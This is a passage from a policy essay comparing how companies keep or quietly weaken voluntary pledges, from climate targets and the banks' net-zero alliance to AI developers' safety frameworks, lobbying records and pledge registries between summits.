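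Companies with inconsistent targets had a 30% chance of meeting them, compared with 86% for the others. A company that expects to miss a target has more reason to change it, so the changes probably did not cause the failures. An unexplained change is therefore a useful sign that work toward the target may have slowed.

Most companies that still report climate targets have not weakened them. The accounting firm PwC analysed about 4,000 companies that reported climate commitments to CDP. According to The Economist's *Remarkable rise of ‘greenhushing’ where companies keep quiet and carry on*, 16% had weakened their goals, 47% had kept them and 37% had strengthened them. As with the 2020 targets, the data omit companies that stopped reporting, so these figures probably understate the retreat.

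BP's retreat was open, which made it easy to criticise but did not help the climate. In 2020, the company promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. The Irish Times' *Why companies are quietly abandoning their climate ambitions* (2025) notes that BP had lost ground to Shell and ExxonMobil, which had never made the same pledges, and that the activist investor Elliott Management was demanding sweeping changes.

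### The collapse of the banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) was a UN-backed group whose members promised to bring the emissions from their lending into line with net zero by 2050. It began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six biggest US banks began leaving in December 2024, and 20 banks had left by the following summer, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. Those 20 were only about 13% of the peak membership, but they included some of the world's largest banks.

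In April 2025, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to drop the requirement to align their financing with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and Triodos Bank left in protest. On 3 October, the remaining members voted to close the alliance. Its guidance for banks is still available.

Legal and political threats drove banks out of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports, because competitors are not supposed to agree on whom they do business with. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) also describes fear of lawsuits, and says that departures accelerated once President Trump took office. Political pressure had started earlier. Texas had already banned local public bodies from dealing with certain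 financial firms over the firms' stance on fossil fuels, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'greenhushing' and is it really a cause for concern?* (2022).

Trellis found that every bank that left the alliance, except Wells Fargo, had kept its net-zero target. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim goals for 2030. The antitrust allegations concerned joint action, so a bank could reduce its legal risk by leaving and still pursue the same target alone.

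Some banks weakened their pledges less visibly, by changing the wording. Transition Pathway Initiative's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* assesses 36 banks, some of which had replaced words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration". Anyone who checks only whether a bank still mentions net zero would miss this change.

The equivalent group for investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, survived by asking less of its members. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the initiative then stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050. It relaunched in late February 2026, according to the energy news service Argus (Gratton, 2026).

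Liability for unmet claims also encourages silence, because a company that never advertised a target gives consumers less to sue over. TotalEnergies, for example, faced a greenwashing lawsuit over its carbon-neutrality advertising. NewClimate Institute notes that French and Swedish companies, which face strict rules on green claims, admitted to greenhushing most often. Those rules probably suppress some honest statements along with misleading ones.

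AI companies that jointly agreed to delay their models might face the same antitrust allegation as the banks. A company that makes the promise alone avoids this problem, but the promise is harder to keep when competitors have not made one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under this commitment, Anthropic would pause if it could not implement those measures in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

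Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and replaced this promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry recommendations. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

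- **Anthropic has a clear lead:** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards:** It will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. One careless competitor is enough to create this situation. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' common-minimum experiment, the lowest proposal set the standard for everyone, and the least careful company can have a similar effect here.

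Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement on the same day. It had found its risk thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company could not meet some of the stricter security requirements by itself. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

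The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic writes that it had handled uncertain cases by adding the safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The argument about competitors is stronger, since a pause by one company might only change who builds a dangerous model. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, no company will pause. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that the later safeguards would be hard to achieve alone, and hoped governments would help by then.

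The timing counts in Anthropic's favor. It changed the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, and it acknowledged that the competitive situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The new policy does less than the old one to stop Anthropic from taking risks, but outsiders will learn more about those risks. Anthropic will publish risk reports every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use, and will commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

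OpenAI had made a similar change to its own framework in April 2025. The revision allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Without that acknowledgement, outsiders might not learn that OpenAI had used the exception.

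### How the AI Safety Index graded the retreat

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative.

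The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing and whistleblower protection. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, mostly in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

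| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences between grades mean little with so few graders, and other experts might weigh the indicators differently. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against developing superintelligence. The finding about the pause promises is more secure than the grades because readers can check it against the companies' old and new policies.

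One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier policy had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework. The four companies that had never published a framework, and so had no pause promise to weaken, received some of the lowest grades.

### Can critics avoid rewarding silence?

Criticism can do harm if it falls mainly on companies that disclose their problems. The few companies whose missed 2020 climate targets reached the news had all admitted missing them. Companies may also respond to bad publicity by altering their figures. Gipper, Sampson and Shi found signs that companies deliberately underreported their direct emissions after climate controversies, which was possible partly because managers have some freedom to decide which operations to count.

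A public version history is the easiest remedy to defend, because it takes almost no work and does not penalise a company for changing its mind. The St.Gallen researchers had to compare years of reports to find changes that a good history would have listed. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for version 3.0, which removed the pause promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. When changes are this frequent, a short list of every promise added, weakened or removed would help more than another long document.

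A notice period would give staff, customers and researchers time to object. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. It could instead wait 60 days before weakening a promise, but still tighten one immediately. Companies and critics would sometimes disagree about whether a change weakens a promise, so the simplest rule is to require notice whenever a company removes or rewrites one. Notice may not change the decision, as with the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, but it gives outsiders time to work out the consequences.

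Stated reasons help only if outsiders can test them. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative attributed its weaker rules to "jurisdictional realities", which nobody could prove wrong. Anthropic's explanation was much better, because readers could examine its account of the biology tests and ask whether uncertainty justified the change. A company should also state what would make it restore the promise. Anthropic partly did so by listing the conditions under which it would still delay a model.

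Protecting good-faith disclosure is harder because a company could admit a small failure to distract from a larger one. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* recommends stricter disclosure rules, clearer guidance and that campaigners avoid "punitive overreaction". Critics could credit a company for reporting a failure promptly, correcting it and letting outsiders check the figures, but they should give no credit for an admission made only after a journalist has the story.

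They should also treat a missing result at least as severely as a bad one. Suppose novices using the invented company's new model score 24% on the laboratory-planning test, above the company's 20% limit. If critics attack a published 24% but ignore an entry marked "not tested", the company does better by skipping the test. Counting the missing entry as a failure removes that advantage. Outsiders can do this only if they know which results to expect, which requires a fixed reporting table and a complete list of models.

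## When companies lobby against what they pledged

A company can keep its pledge, publish every result and still work against the pledge's purpose by lobbying. Suppose a steelmaker promises net zero by 2050 while its trade association persuades the government to delay a carbon tax. The lobbying could easily do more harm than the pledge does good, because the delay affects every steelmaker in the country and the pledge covers only one company's emissions.

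According to a recommendation in the UN expert group's *Integrity Matters*, companies "cannot lobby to undermine ambitious government climate policies either directly or through trade associations" (quoted in InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash*, 2023). A UN checklist on the group's guidance also asks companies to show that their lobbying fits their transition plan, and to have an "escalation strategy" for trade associations that keep opposing climate policy.

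### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

InfluenceMap is a nonprofit think tank that tracks more than 1,000 companies and 330 trade associations, according to InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025). Its researchers work in five steps, which InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes:

1. They collect public evidence of a company's positions from its websites, social media, financial filings, executives' statements and reliable news reports. They also read what the company told governments in official consultations, sometimes by using freedom of information laws.
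2. They compare each piece of evidence with an outside benchmark. For a specific climate policy, this is usually the government's own proposal. For broader questions, such as how long to keep burning gas, it is the IPCC's analysis. They also use the IPCC when a government has left the Paris Agreement.
3. They score each piece from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition.
4. They combine the scores into a number from 0 to 100. Consultation responses and statements by top executives carry the most weight, and positions on specific policies count for more than general statements. Recent evidence counts for more than old evidence, and anything older than five years drops out.
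5. They score the company's trade associations in the same way and add them to the total. An association counts for more if the company sits on its board, and for less if the company has publicly disagreed with it.

The total determines the company's grade, from A+ to F. A total above 75 means its lobbying broadly supports the Paris goals, and one below 50 means it increasingly obstructs them.

The shoe company from the earlier example strongly supports renewable energy on its website (+2), but in a consultation it asks the government to weaken a carbon tax (−1). If the consultation response has three times the weight, the average is (2 − 3) ÷ 4, or −0.25, which is about 44 on a scale where −2 is 0 and +2 is 100. If the company also sits on the board of an association that scores 20, and associations make up a quarter of the total, its total falls to 38. These weights are invented, but the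 example shows how a company can publish a supportive website and still get a poor grade.

ExxonMobil has a net-zero pledge, but InfluenceMap graded its lobbying between D and F in 2023, meaning the lobbying conflicted with the Paris goals. The company had also publicly supported a carbon tax for years. In June 2021, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, Unearthed, published a secretly filmed interview in which ExxonMobil lobbyist Keith McCoy called this support a good talking point because a carbon tax would never happen. The chief executive, Darren Woods, said the comments did not represent the company's position.

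InfluenceMap would not normally see a private remark like McCoy's. It acknowledges that its scores leave out private meetings and undisclosed payments, and that they cannot show whether a company's lobbying changed a particular decision. According to InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions*, the scores also exclude the company's own emissions, so a company can get a good grade for lobbying while its emissions rise.

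When the benchmark is a government's proposal, a company that opposes it because it prefers another effective policy can also get a negative score for that piece of evidence. A typical score combines hundreds of pieces of evidence, so one unfair mark matters less, but a company's position on a single bill may be a poor basis for judging it.

### How many pledgers lobby in line with their pledges

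InfluenceMap's 2023 study of almost 300 of the world's largest companies found that 58% of them had a net-zero or similar target but did not sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the Paris goals. About 87% of all the companies had such a target, so about two-thirds of those with a target did not sufficiently support these policies.

The headline makes the companies look somewhat worse than the details do. Only 21.5% of all the companies, or about a quarter of those with targets, had lobbying that clearly conflicted with the Paris goals. The other 36.5% supported some climate policies and appeared not to support others. InfluenceMap also counted how many of each company's web pages used net-zero terms, and found almost no relationship between that count and the company's lobbying (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match).

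The biggest emitters do worse. Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025) covers 164 of them on behalf of more than 600 investors, and InfluenceMap assessed their lobbying. While 80% had a long-term emissions target, only 2% met the criteria for lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement, down from 4% a year earlier. Another 74% met some of the criteria and 23% met none. Lobbying by the companies' trade associations was worse than the year before, though the companies' own lobbying was not.

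Investors have had more success getting companies to review their lobbying. Of the 164 companies, 39% had published such a review, and the share was 69% in Europe. Climate Action 100+ (2025) reports that the quality of lobbying disclosures in North America fell by more than 20% in a year.

The longer trend is better. Among companies that lobby actively on climate, the share whose positions matched the science rose from 5% in 2020 to 15% in 2024. *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*, a Guardian article reprinted by e-mc2.gr, reports that the share of large companies in the European Union rated as aligned rose from 3% to 23% after 2019, while the share rated as misaligned fell from 34% to 14%. Trade associations lagged behind their members there too, so it matters that InfluenceMap counts them.

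A company's lobbying can also help outsiders predict what it will do. *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation, and the Green Transition* finds that the direction of a company's environmental lobbying predicts its later toxic emissions, while its green innovation does not. Many companies with green inventions also lobbied heavily against environmental rules. Neither environmental ratings nor institutional investors accounted for the lobbying.

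### What AI companies have told lawmakers

InfluenceMap's method needs a different benchmark for AI. The IPCC sets out ways to limit warming to 1.5°C, but nobody has set out which AI policies would keep risk acceptable, so a score for "good" AI lobbying would mostly reflect the scorer's opinions. Comparing a company's lobbying with its own promises is more neutral. The best evidence is the kind that InfluenceMap weights most heavily, such as letters to lawmakers and executives' public statements.

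The companies disagreed most clearly over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the bill would require companies to test their largest models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to do. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it.

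In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to limit the power the bill would give the state to act before a disaster and to drop plans for a new regulator. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

The companies took positions on three other sets of rules:

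- **Federal pre-emption of state laws:** In its submission on the US AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies from state rules. Amodei argued in the New York Times on 5 June that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt, and asked for a national transparency standard.
- **The EU's AI Act and its code of practice:** In a 2022 paper to EU officials, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they would sign the code, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused on 18 July, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security.
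- **California's SB 53:** Anthropic endorsed this bill, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, on 8 September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom on 12 August, asking California to accept companies' compliance with federal agreements or the EU code in place of separate state requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

OpenAI has since moved towards supporting compulsory rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company called for national regulation on 9 September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills about independent checks on AI.

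The federal government has moved the other way. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI rules, according to an October 2026 Associated Press report carried by the US broadcaster KSL. His administration had already cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. After the companies signed the White House accord, he praised their "tremendous self-policing". A government can therefore use a voluntary promise to argue that it doesn't need a law, whether or not the companies intended this. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

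### Money in the 2026 elections

Political committees backed by AI companies and their executives have been raising money for the November 2026 US elections. The table shows how much three groups of donors had given or were planning to spend as of February 2026.

| Committee | Money | Donors | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and other technology investors | One national framework in place of differing state laws |
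| Meta's own committees | $65 million planned, according to the New York Times | Meta | Support for state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic, announced on 12 February 2026 | Anthropic and others | Stronger safeguards, and no pre-emption of state laws without a strong federal standard |

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have written safety plans. At Seoul, OpenAI had promised to publish such a plan, and Brockman later signed the White House accord on the company's behalf. But the Brockmans gave the group their own money, and OpenAI isn't responsible for every political choice its president makes.

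InfluenceMap's treatment of trade associations suggests a reasonable way to weigh political donations. A company's donation would count in full, while a top executive's would count for less, and less still if the company publicly disagreed with the committee. Ignoring executives' donations entirely would be a mistake, because a company could then avoid scrutiny by leaving political spending to its founders. Donations are weaker evidence than letters about a bill, since a donor may agree with only some of a committee's policies.

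### Does support for regulation show sincerity?

Companies tend to support the rules that suit them. A company that sells heat pumps, for example, has good commercial reasons to support a carbon tax. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that US-listed companies spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, while the supporters do more green innovation.

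AI companies have similar incentives. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and stopped competitors from doing less. OpenAI could benefit from a national law that replaced stricter rules in California and New York. KSL reports that some critics thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's September calls to slow AI development were meant to please investors before the companies listed their shares.

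Support for a law is weak evidence that a company is sincere about its pledge, but opposition can be stronger evidence that it isn't. A company that intends to keep a costly promise should usually want its competitors to do the same, because otherwise it bears the cost alone. An enforced common minimum would require them to, so a company that opposes one must have some other reason. One possible reason is that it wants to remain free to break its promise.

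A company can oppose one bill and still be sincere about its pledge. The housemate who promised to turn her radiator off at night could fairly object to a rule that required this but also fined everybody £100 whenever the heating bill went up. Likewise, an AI company may object to a bill's penalties, its definition of a frontier model or its effect on developers who release their models openly. It may also sincerely prefer one federal law to 50 state ones.

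A narrower test, which avoids most of this problem, is whether the company opposes making what it promised compulsory. To apply it, a critic finds the part of the bill that would require what the company promised and checks whether the company objected to that part or to something else. If the company opposed the whole bill, the critic looks for an alternative it supported that would also make the promise compulsory. "We prefer federal rules" is a good answer if the company backs a specific federal bill, but a poor one if it asks for voluntary federal arrangements.

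| Company and case | What it had promised | What it did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 (2024) | To test for severe risks and publish a safety framework | Opposed the whole bill and said that regulation should be federal | Unclear without a specific federal alternative |
| OpenAI, federal submission (2025) | The same | Proposed a voluntary partnership in place of state rules | Fails |
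| OpenAI, call for national rules (2026) | The same, and later an outside evaluator | Asked for mandatory rules | Passes in principle; its position on a specific federal bill would show more |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 (2024) | To test for severe risks and publish a safety framework | Asked for weaker enforcement before harm occurs, then gave qualified support | Partly passes |
| Anthropic, SB 53 (2025) | The same | Endorsed the bill | Passes |
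| Meta, EU code (2025) | The same | Refused to sign any of the code | Unclear, because the AI Act applies to Meta anyway |

Meta's case shows why critics should look at each part of a law separately. Meta could have objected to the code's other chapters and still signed the one on safety and security, as xAI did. Its refusal suggests that it also disliked that chapter or saw no benefit in signing, but it doesn't show that Meta opposed the legal duty to manage severe risks.

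OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act does not fail the test, because the company wrote it before making its White House or Seoul commitments. A company can also change its mind, so critics should give more weight to its recent positions, as InfluenceMap does. OpenAI deserves credit for moving from supporting voluntary arrangements in 2025 to supporting mandatory rules in 2026, even if public pressure after the Hugging Face attack helped cause the change.

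A company that has promised very little can easily pass this test. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised at Seoul, would fail if it opposed a law requiring one. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it could oppose the same law and still pass. The test measures only whether a company's lobbying matches its pledges, so critics need to judge separately whether those pledges are strong enough.

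All six signatories of the White House accord agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, so critics can cite that promise against any of them. If a bill made this a requirement, critics could see which companies were willing to be bound by it. A company could fairly dispute who may act as an auditor or how much the auditor may publish, but it would have a hard time explaining why an audit it had agreed to should remain optional.

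## Who keeps a pledge cycle going between summits

Critics can hold a company to an old promise only if someone has kept the text and remembers to bring it up. The UNFCCC secretariat does this for countries' climate pledges, regardless of who hosts the annual Conference of the Parties (COP). The AI summits have no such office. COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, tested the value of having one in November 2026, when governments failed to agree on the conference's main political statement.

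### An ordinary year in the climate talks

The secretariat has employed around 450 people in recent years, most of them in Bonn. They post each country's NDC in a public registry, collect progress reports, coordinate the expert reviewers and prepare the meetings. They work for the governments and cannot give them orders.

Governments agreed on a two-year core budget of €81.5 million for 2026–2027, 10% more than for the previous two years, according to ThePrint. A draft budget decision from UNFCCC (2025) estimates that another €16.2 million is needed to help delegates take part and about €143 million for supplementary activities, and invites governments to contribute to both funds. If all the money arrives, the secretariat will have about €120 million a year, only a third of it from the core budget. UNFCCC's *Preparation of the budget for the biennium 2026-2027* notes that auditors had found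 the secretariat's growing dependence on supplementary money a problem for its operations.

The core budget isn't secure either. The United States is responsible for the largest share, 22%, but President Trump has halted international climate funding. Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks* reports that Bloomberg Philanthropies, a private foundation, has pledged to fill the gap. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) says the secretariat had asked for roughly €46 million a year, about €5 million more than it got. The article links the shortage of money to cancelled regional climate weeks.

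Two committees open to all governments, called the subsidiary bodies, do much of the drafting. One deals with science and technology and the other with implementation. They meet in Bonn every June and again at the COP, where ministers take over what the committees could not settle. In June 2026, they agreed to send the COP in Antalya a package of texts on a "just transition mechanism", which would support workers and communities as countries stop using fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that many diplomats left that session complaining that trust had weakened.

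The presidency of the UN climate conference changes every year. The host chairs the conference, chooses themes and looks for compromises. In 2026, Türkiye held the presidency while Australia led the negotiations. The two countries and Brazil, the previous host, jointly consulted the heads of national delegations in March to ease the handover, according to UNFCCC's *The Road to Antalya* (2026).

The IPCC supplies the science. Its authors are unpaid, and governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it in later negotiations, but the approval process also lets governments block findings they dislike. In 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on cutting emissions, although the full report kept them. Governments also control the IPCC's money and schedule. Berwyn (2026),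 in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, reports that scientists working on the next reports warned about both in an open letter.

### What failed in Antalya and what went ahead

A cover decision is a political statement that draws together a conference's results. The one proposed in Antalya, called the Antalya Pact, failed when the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a final draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *No deal* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, counts it as the third since 1995, perhaps by including the 2000 conference in The Hague, which broke up without a deal and resumed the following year.

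Governments still adopted dozens of decisions. Daily Sabah counts 46 under the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, while Hürriyet Daily News, citing the presidency, reports agreement on 36 agenda items. Both figures could be right, since one agenda item can produce several decisions. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, UNFCCC executive secretary Simon Stiell (2026) lists examples but gives no total. The previous COP adopted 56 decisions (UNFCCC, 2026), so if 46 is correct, the number fell by about a fifth.

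What happens next to each piece of work is a more useful measure of progress than the number of decisions. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of the results as fairly limited or procedural.

| Item | Result in Antalya | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antalya Pact | Not adopted | Nothing, because the text has no standing |
| Climate finance work programme | Adopted, without new money | Written comments by 28 February 2027, then reviews in November 2027 and November 2028 |
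| Just transition mechanism | Agreement to build it in stages, but not on its functions or governance | The subsidiary bodies work on a draft in June 2027 |
| Talks on cutting emissions faster (the Mitigation Work Programme) | No agreement on extending them | Automatically on the agenda of COP32 |
| Guidance on the features of NDCs | No agreement | Automatically on the agenda of COP32 |
| Countries' second progress reports | No decision needed | Still due on 31 December 2026 |

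The finance dates come from Libnanews' *COP31*. The automatic entries follow from Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, under which an item left unfinished at one session goes onto the agenda of the next unless governments decide otherwise (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). COP32 was already scheduled for 8 to 19 November 2027 in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

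The pledge cycle continued throughout the dispute. The presidency's draft of 16 November recorded new NDCs from 163 parties by 9 November, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026). Three days later, a revised UNFCCC draft raised the count to 167 as of 18 November. Governments did not need the pact to submit a plan or a progress report, because the treaty and earlier decisions already required them to do so.

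This makes Antalya a milder test than the headlines suggest. The treaty doesn't require a cover decision, and Chatterjee and Kung report that one negotiator asked the presidency to end the practice. Failure to agree on the formal agenda items matters more. Governments first postponed guidance on the features of NDCs in 2018 and will try again to agree on it in 2027. Rule 16 keeps an unfinished item on the agenda, but governments can keep postponing it, and every delay benefits countries with vague NDCs.

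### How a few countries can block a decision

Climate negotiators decide by consensus partly because they never agreed on how to vote. Since the 1990s, they have worked under draft rules of procedure, without the rule on voting. In practice, a decision passes if no country formally objects, so a small group can stop it.

Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft on the Mitigation Work Programme, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank quoted by Down To Earth (2026). At COP30 a year earlier, provisions on halting deforestation had wide support, and many delegations wanted a reference to phasing out fossil fuels. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that neither made it into the adopted decision. In Antalya, the EU and its allies also blocked a text, in their case because they thought it was too weak. India and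 China had reservations about it but were willing to accept it.

Without a vote, it is also hard to tell how much support a proposal has. Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 countries wanted the pact to restate the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for Third World Network, an organisation critical of the EU's role, say the claim of 130 supporters proved wrong and over 100 developing countries did not back the proposal. But they are describing support for a specific roadmap, which goes further than restating an existing commitment, so a government could support the restatement and oppose the roadmap.

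Consensus has the advantage that no government can claim others imposed a decision on it. With majority voting, a large coalition could adopt a stronger text, but the biggest oil producers could then ignore it. Berwyn (2026) reports in *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* that independent experts nevertheless want new voting rules. Governments had decision-making on the agenda in Antalya but could not reach consensus on it.

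The secretariat cannot break such a deadlock. When Stiell tried to intervene in the closing session, Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister presiding, asked him to return to his seat, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia to Pick Up the Pieces*. In December, Stiell announced plans to work more systematically with past, present and future hosts, and to give the secretariat's advice more influence over their priorities. He wants the COPs to build on each other instead of being "discrete annual events". As head of the secretariat, he has an interest in giving it more influence. Still, if climate hosts can start afresh each year despite a permanent office and three decades of rules, it will be even harder to get AI summit hosts to build on each other's work.

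The hosts' own initiatives are the most likely to disappear. Around 80 countries signed a voluntary target, promoted by the COP31 presidency, for electricity to supply 35% of consumers' energy by 2035. The target was outside the formal negotiations, so Rule 16 does not put it on Ethiopia's agenda. AI summit pledges are in the same position. Stiell's remedy for voluntary climate pledges is to redevelop a public portal that tracks what companies, cities and coalitions have promised and done. It is a closer model for an AI registry than the list of NDCs, because companies can appear in it without joining a treaty.

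### What the AI summits leave behind

AI summit hosts pass no formal duties on to their successors. The Seoul text is on a UK government website, but no official registry records whether the signatories of each text kept their promises. METR's list of company safety frameworks fills part of the gap, but METR maintains it voluntarily and could stop at any time.

Two months before the New Delhi summit, that list still showed six Seoul signatories without a framework, but the New Delhi commitments covered other subjects. Under a rule like Rule 16, the Indian hosts would have had to put the six missing frameworks on the agenda or openly decide to leave them off.

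The Geneva summit in June 2027 is the best opportunity so far to carry a list of promises from one meeting to the next, because Switzerland plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. Brazil, Türkiye and Australia consulted each other in a similar way in March. But this continuity will end in 2028 unless the two governments give the list to someone who will keep maintaining it after their summits.

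### Who could hold a registry

Four international AI bodies could in principle take on the job, though governments designed none of them for it.

About 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, but the writers decide its content. No government approves the wording, so the report is faster to produce than an IPCC summary and harder to weaken, but also easier for a government to ignore.

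The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss such evidence. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

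The international network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the EU. The institutes have run joint tests of AI models, and the British institute coordinates the network. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits a technical group better than a body that monitors pledges.

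| Body | Why it could hold a registry | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | It already follows the summit calendar and has a small secretariat | Its authors would have to chase late companies as well as assess research |
| UN scientific panel | Almost every country belongs to the UN | Its experts are part-time, and the US government opposed it |
| UN Global Dialogue | It could question companies in public | It is a meeting, with nobody whose main job is to keep records |
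| Network of institutes | Its staff understand the tests and already deal with the companies | China is not a member, and some institutes need companies' goodwill to get access to models |

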